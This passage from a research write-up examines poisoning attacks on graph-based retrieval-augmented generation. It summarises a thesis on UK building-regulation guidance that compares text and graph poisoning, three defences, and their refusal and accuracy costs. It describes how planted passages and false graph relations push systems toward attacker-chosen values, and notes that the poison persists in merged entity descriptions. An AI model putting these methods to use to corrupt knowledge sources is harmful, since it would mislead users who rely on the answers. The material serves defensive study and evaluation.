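LogicPoison would be a natural attack to test, since Xiao and colleagues designed it to target both frequent entities and those that particular questions need. The attacker should know which passages are protected and be able to alter the same number of words in other passages. In a second test, the attacker should delete bridge triples, as Tang and colleagues did, and the defender should lock triples instead of passages. A defence based on degree could do well in the first test but fail in the second.

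The experiment would also need several rebuilds of the graph from clean text, because extraction alone can change the answers. It should report results separately for questions whose chains pass through hubs and questions that depend on sparsely connected bridges. If protecting text by degree worked no better than protecting the same amount of text at random, a hub's many edges would not be a good enough reason to protect it first.

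## What defences cost in refusals and lost accuracy

A defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by making the system refuse to answer. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, Yingyan He measured how often this happens. The experiments used LightRAG on UK guidance for meeting the building regulations. The graph had 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. Its average degree was 3.8, compared with at most 1.5 in the graphs that Liang and colleagues attacked with GragPoison. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and their tests in October 2026, before running any attack.

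### A strict rule for success

Most of the 150 questions ask for values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack on a question succeeds only if the answer contains the attacker's value, contains none of the correct values, and isn't a refusal:

$$s = \mathbb{1}[\text{no correct value}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{attacker's value}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{not a refusal}].$$

If the correct width is 1,000 mm and the attacker plants 900 mm, the attack succeeds only if the system answers 900 mm. An answer of 750 mm, or one that gives both the correct and planted values, doesn't count. The system answered each question three times, and a target counted as a success if the attack worked at least twice. On clean text, none of 450 answers counted as a success, so these rates, unlike LogicPoison's, don't include mistakes the system would have made anyway.

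The rule can also miss real harm. Yingyan He planted three fake notices announcing 2026 amendments, and all 18 answers repeated the false value as the current requirement. None counted as a successful attack, because the answers also gave the correct value, though they described it as out of date. Someone designing a building would probably have followed the false value.

### Text poisoning and graph poisoning compared

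The thesis compares two attacks, each allowed five planted passages per question. The text attack follows PoisonedRAG. The graph attack, adapted from GragPoison, picks an entity that appears in more than one part of the guidance, such as hot water, and adds a false relation about where a rule applies.

Yingyan He predicted that the graph attack would succeed more often than the text attack, but it succeeded on 22 of the 150 targets and the text attack on 33. On 20 targets only the text attack succeeded, and on nine only the graph attack did. This is evidence against the prediction, but because the study registered seven main tests, it is too weak to establish that text poisoning works better. The graph attack was also at a slight disadvantage, because seven targets had no usable entity or construction and were counted as failures. Excluding those seven, the text attack succeeded on 31 targets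 and the graph attack on 22.

Retrieval didn't limit the text attack. With one planted passage, every answer cited it, but only 13% of answers met the strict rule. With five, 24% did, and the planted passages made up about 42% of the cited references, up from 22%, but the correct evidence was still present.

The comparison indirectly tests whether shared entities make better targets. For 60 targets, the attacked entity was also connected to another target, and the graph attack succeeded on 9 of these and the text attack on 11. On the other 83, the graph attack succeeded 13 times and the text attack 20 times. The graph attack came closer to the text attack on shared entities, but chance could easily explain the difference. Yingyan He didn't choose targets by degree, so the study can't show whether hubs are easier to poison.

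### Why the rates are so much lower than in other papers

Liang and colleagues reported success rates of 77% to 95% for GragPoison against LightRAG, while the graph attack here succeeded on 15% of targets. Much of the gap comes from scoring, since their main results count any wrong answer as a success. The closest measure in Yingyan He's thesis is disruption, the share of answers missing the correct value, regardless of what replaced it.

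| Attack on LightRAG | Liang and colleagues, any wrong answer | Yingyan He, correct value missing | Yingyan He, strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text (PoisonedRAG) | 57–63% | 60–62% | 22–27% |
| Graph (GragPoison or adapted) | 77–95% | 50–52% | 17–18% |

The looser measure removes the gap for the text attack, though the close match may be partly luck, because the questions and models differ. A large gap remains for the graph attack, and scoring can't explain all of it, because GragPoison did almost as well on Microsoft's GraphRAG when it had to produce a particular wrong answer.

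The adapted attack omits GragPoison's most effective component, the claim that the false fact is more recent. Yingyan He left it out so that the two layers could be compared without giving one attack a more convincing justification for its false fact. The comparison between layers is therefore fair, but it doesn't test the strongest graph attack against the strongest text attack.

Other differences could also matter. Liang and colleagues generated their questions from paths in the graph, while Yingyan He wrote them from the documents. The answers came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much newer model than the GPT-4o-mini used in the GragPoison tests. Some questions require several values. One asks for three stair widths, and an answer with only one false width doesn't count as a success.

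Graph size alone is a less likely explanation. When Liang and colleagues built the graph from a quarter of their MuSiQue text, GragPoison's success rate was 92.5%, compared with 89.2% for the full text. But their full graph had only 823 relations, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of size in a graph with 22,751.

### Three layers in eight combinations

Yingyan He built three defences that can be switched on separately:

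- The source filter gives a low rank to passages from files that are not on an approved list. It checks each file's digital fingerprint and also looks for unusual passages.
- The graph check compares relations with a table of 145 correct values taken from the guidance, and deletes relations that contradict the table. The table covers about half of the questions.
- The answer check uses a small language model to compare each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites. Unless the evidence supports the sentence, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original document.

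The test used the graph attack on 72 questions and left the other 78 unattacked. The table gives percentages for all eight combinations, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

| Defences switched on | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions correct | Other questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Source filter | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
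| Graph check | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Source filter and graph check | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Source filter and answer check | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| All three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 23.1 |

The registered target was to at least halve the attack success rate, to 7.9% or less. Six of the seven defended combinations met it. Four of those six included the answer check, which made the system refuse 69% to 80% of attacked questions and lowered accuracy on the others by 58 to 74 points. With all three defences on, the system gave fewer correct answers to attacked questions than with no defence.

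The answer check barely distinguished poisoned questions from clean ones. With all three defences on, it withheld answers to 73% of clean questions. In these runs, it never flagged an answer as contradicted by the evidence, only as unconfirmed. This was partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. A check that received the exact supporting passage might refuse far less often, so this refusal rate may not apply to answer checking in general.

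The graph check made no measurable difference. The attack's false claims were about where rules apply, and a table of correct numbers can't disprove them. Deleting a relation from the graph also leaves the planted passage in the text, where the model can still read it.

Testing each defence separately would have been misleading. The source filter added 43 points of accuracy on attacked questions on its own, but only 15 when the answer check was already on. The answer check lowered accuracy the most when the filter was also on, because it withheld many answers that the filter had made correct.

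How much accuracy the source filter itself loses can depend on a small design choice. In a separate test on clean text, accuracy didn't change, and the results ruled out a loss of more than 4.6 points, just within the study's limit of 5. A variant that used a different graph search to judge whether a passage was unusual lost 32 points.

### Two ways to reach zero

In a hypothetical example, an attacker targets 100 questions, and users ask another 100 that nobody has attacked. Two defences each reduce attack success to zero.

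| Outcome | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's answer | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 60 | 90 | 19 |
| Other wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Correct on the 100 other questions | 90 | 90 | 25 |

Defence A corrects the answers, while Defence B mostly stops answering. B looks better on accuracy among answered questions, at 95% against 90%, because that measure leaves out B's 80 refusals. The difference shows only in the refusal rate and the number of correct answers out of all 100 questions.

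Refusing can be useful. For a stair width, a refusal is much safer than a false number. If B refused the same 80 attacked questions but still got 90 of the others right, it would be detecting attacks. A paper therefore also needs to report accuracy on clean questions. Yingyan He found that none of the papers reviewed in the thesis gives the refusal rate of its defence.

An attacker may want the system to refuse to answer, and a defence that refuses readily helps such an attacker. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) that one planted document can make a plain retrieval system refuse a particular question. In the thesis, switching on all three defences cut the graph attack's success rate from 15.7% to zero but raised the share of answers without the correct value from 53% to 88%.

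Scoring rules can also wrongly count a refusal as a successful attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that if the attacker's answer is "no", a simple text match finds it inside "I do not know".

Checking responses for the attacker's answer by text match can also hide a defence's benefit. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) recorded four answers to every question, with and without poison and with and without a defence. They tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, a filter for plain retrieval, on 100 HotpotQA questions with a few planted passages. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses without the defence and 60 with it, having disappeared from 20 and appeared in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read these 40 cases and found that 16 of the disappearances were real improvements, while only 6 of the new appearances were real failures.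 In the other 14 new appearances, the system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

When a language model judged the answers, the same defence cut endorsements of the attacker's answer from 35 to 11. On Natural Questions, changing the scoring rule reversed the ranking of two defences. Dahal and Xiong couldn't establish how much TrustRAG reduced accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions, because the judge gave no clear verdict on 147 of the 200 answers.

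Filters do similar harm when they discard honest documents. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 didn't report the false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence uses. A detector can rank texts well and still perform badly at its threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical texts with shuffled words to a normal length, one detector still ranked poisoned texts above clean ones about 95% of the time, but it missed 98.6% of them at its fixed threshold.

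### Poison in the graph's descriptions

The source filter blocked every planted passage, but a few attacks still succeeded. With the filter alone, 5 of 216 answers met the strict rule, and with the filter and the graph check, 4 did. None of these nine answers cited a planted passage. Yingyan He examined everything the model received in two similar cases from a later run and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions of entities and relations in both.

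The graph's merged descriptions don't record their source documents. The filter runs when a question arrives, so it can remove a document's passages but not the wording already merged into the graph. A hub's description probably draws on more documents than most, which would make a false sentence in it harder to trace.

The same gap also hid the filter's real cost. In the main tests, every honest document was on the approved list, so the filter had no reason to reject any of them. Yingyan He therefore added a genuine 2026 amendment and wrote 20 questions that depended on it:

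| Amendment | Correct answers out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Not in the system | 3 |
| In the system, but not on the approved list | 17 |
| In the system and on the approved list | 16 |

Leaving the amendment off the list did no harm because its content still reached the model through the descriptions. The thesis recommends checking documents before indexing, which would stop poisoned text from reaching the model this way. But it would also keep out legitimate documents that the operator had not yet approved, and the first row suggests how much harm that could do.

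Another option is to record a source for every fact, as El Amrani and Galárraga do. Their system traced the answer back to the source text for 193 of 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 118 of 200 from MuSiQue. It gave no answer for 66 of the MuSiQue questions, since it doesn't fall back on text when a query finds nothing. These figures are optimistic because the model that built the graphs and queries could see the expected answers.

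*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) examines systems in which a language model explores a graph step by step, and finds that entities the model visits but doesn't cite can affect its answer. A planted node could therefore influence which evidence the model finds without appearing in the citations, even if those citations are accurate.

*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in graphs that several people or programs can edit. One writer's edges can change which of another writer's honest records the system selects, so checking the source of the selected records finds nothing wrong. When a source check applied after selection also dropped records within two hops, it did worse than no defence. Such a rule could drop especially many records around hubs. In the graph of H and K, a false resident attached to H has six of the nine original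 nodes within two hops, while one attached to e has two.

Fei and colleagues' alternative counts a writer's edges only where they touch that writer's own records. In a test with two writers, this did not reduce recall, and the correct record was selected as often as it would have been if the attacker's edges had been deleted. They also predicted which selections an attacker could change by comparing the score the attacker's edges could add with the score gap between the last record selected and the next one. On a new graph, when a selection that changed was compared with one that didn't, the changed one had the higher predicted risk about 99% of the time. This measures exposure more directly than degree does, because a record with few edges can be safe if its score lead is large.

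### An attacker who knows the defences

Yingyan He also tested three attacks, each designed to evade one layer of the defence. With all three layers on, none did better than the ordinary graph attack. But the source filter removed every planted passage, so the other two layers had none to check.

A later test used only the answer check. An attack designed to evade this check placed each false claim next to a supporting sentence, and the number of answers that got past the check rose from 5 to 17 out of 213. But an attack designed to evade the source filter, which was switched off, raised the number from 5 to 18. Neither design significantly increased the number of successful attacks.

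These results are weak evidence that the defences would withstand a determined attacker. The attack on the answer check was supposed to revise its text in response to the checker's verdicts, but the software never passed them back. The attack on the graph check could produce poison for only 32 of 72 questions. None of the three attacks was designed to use the graph's descriptions, the one route that every layer left open.

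The defence results also come from one system, one language model and one collection of carefully written official guidance. The eight combinations were tested only against the graph attack. The source filter would probably block the text attack's passages too, since they come from unapproved files, but its effect on poison in the descriptions could differ. In an open collection such as the web, an operator couldn't list every honest source in advance, so the filter may cause more refusals or lose more accuracy than it did here.
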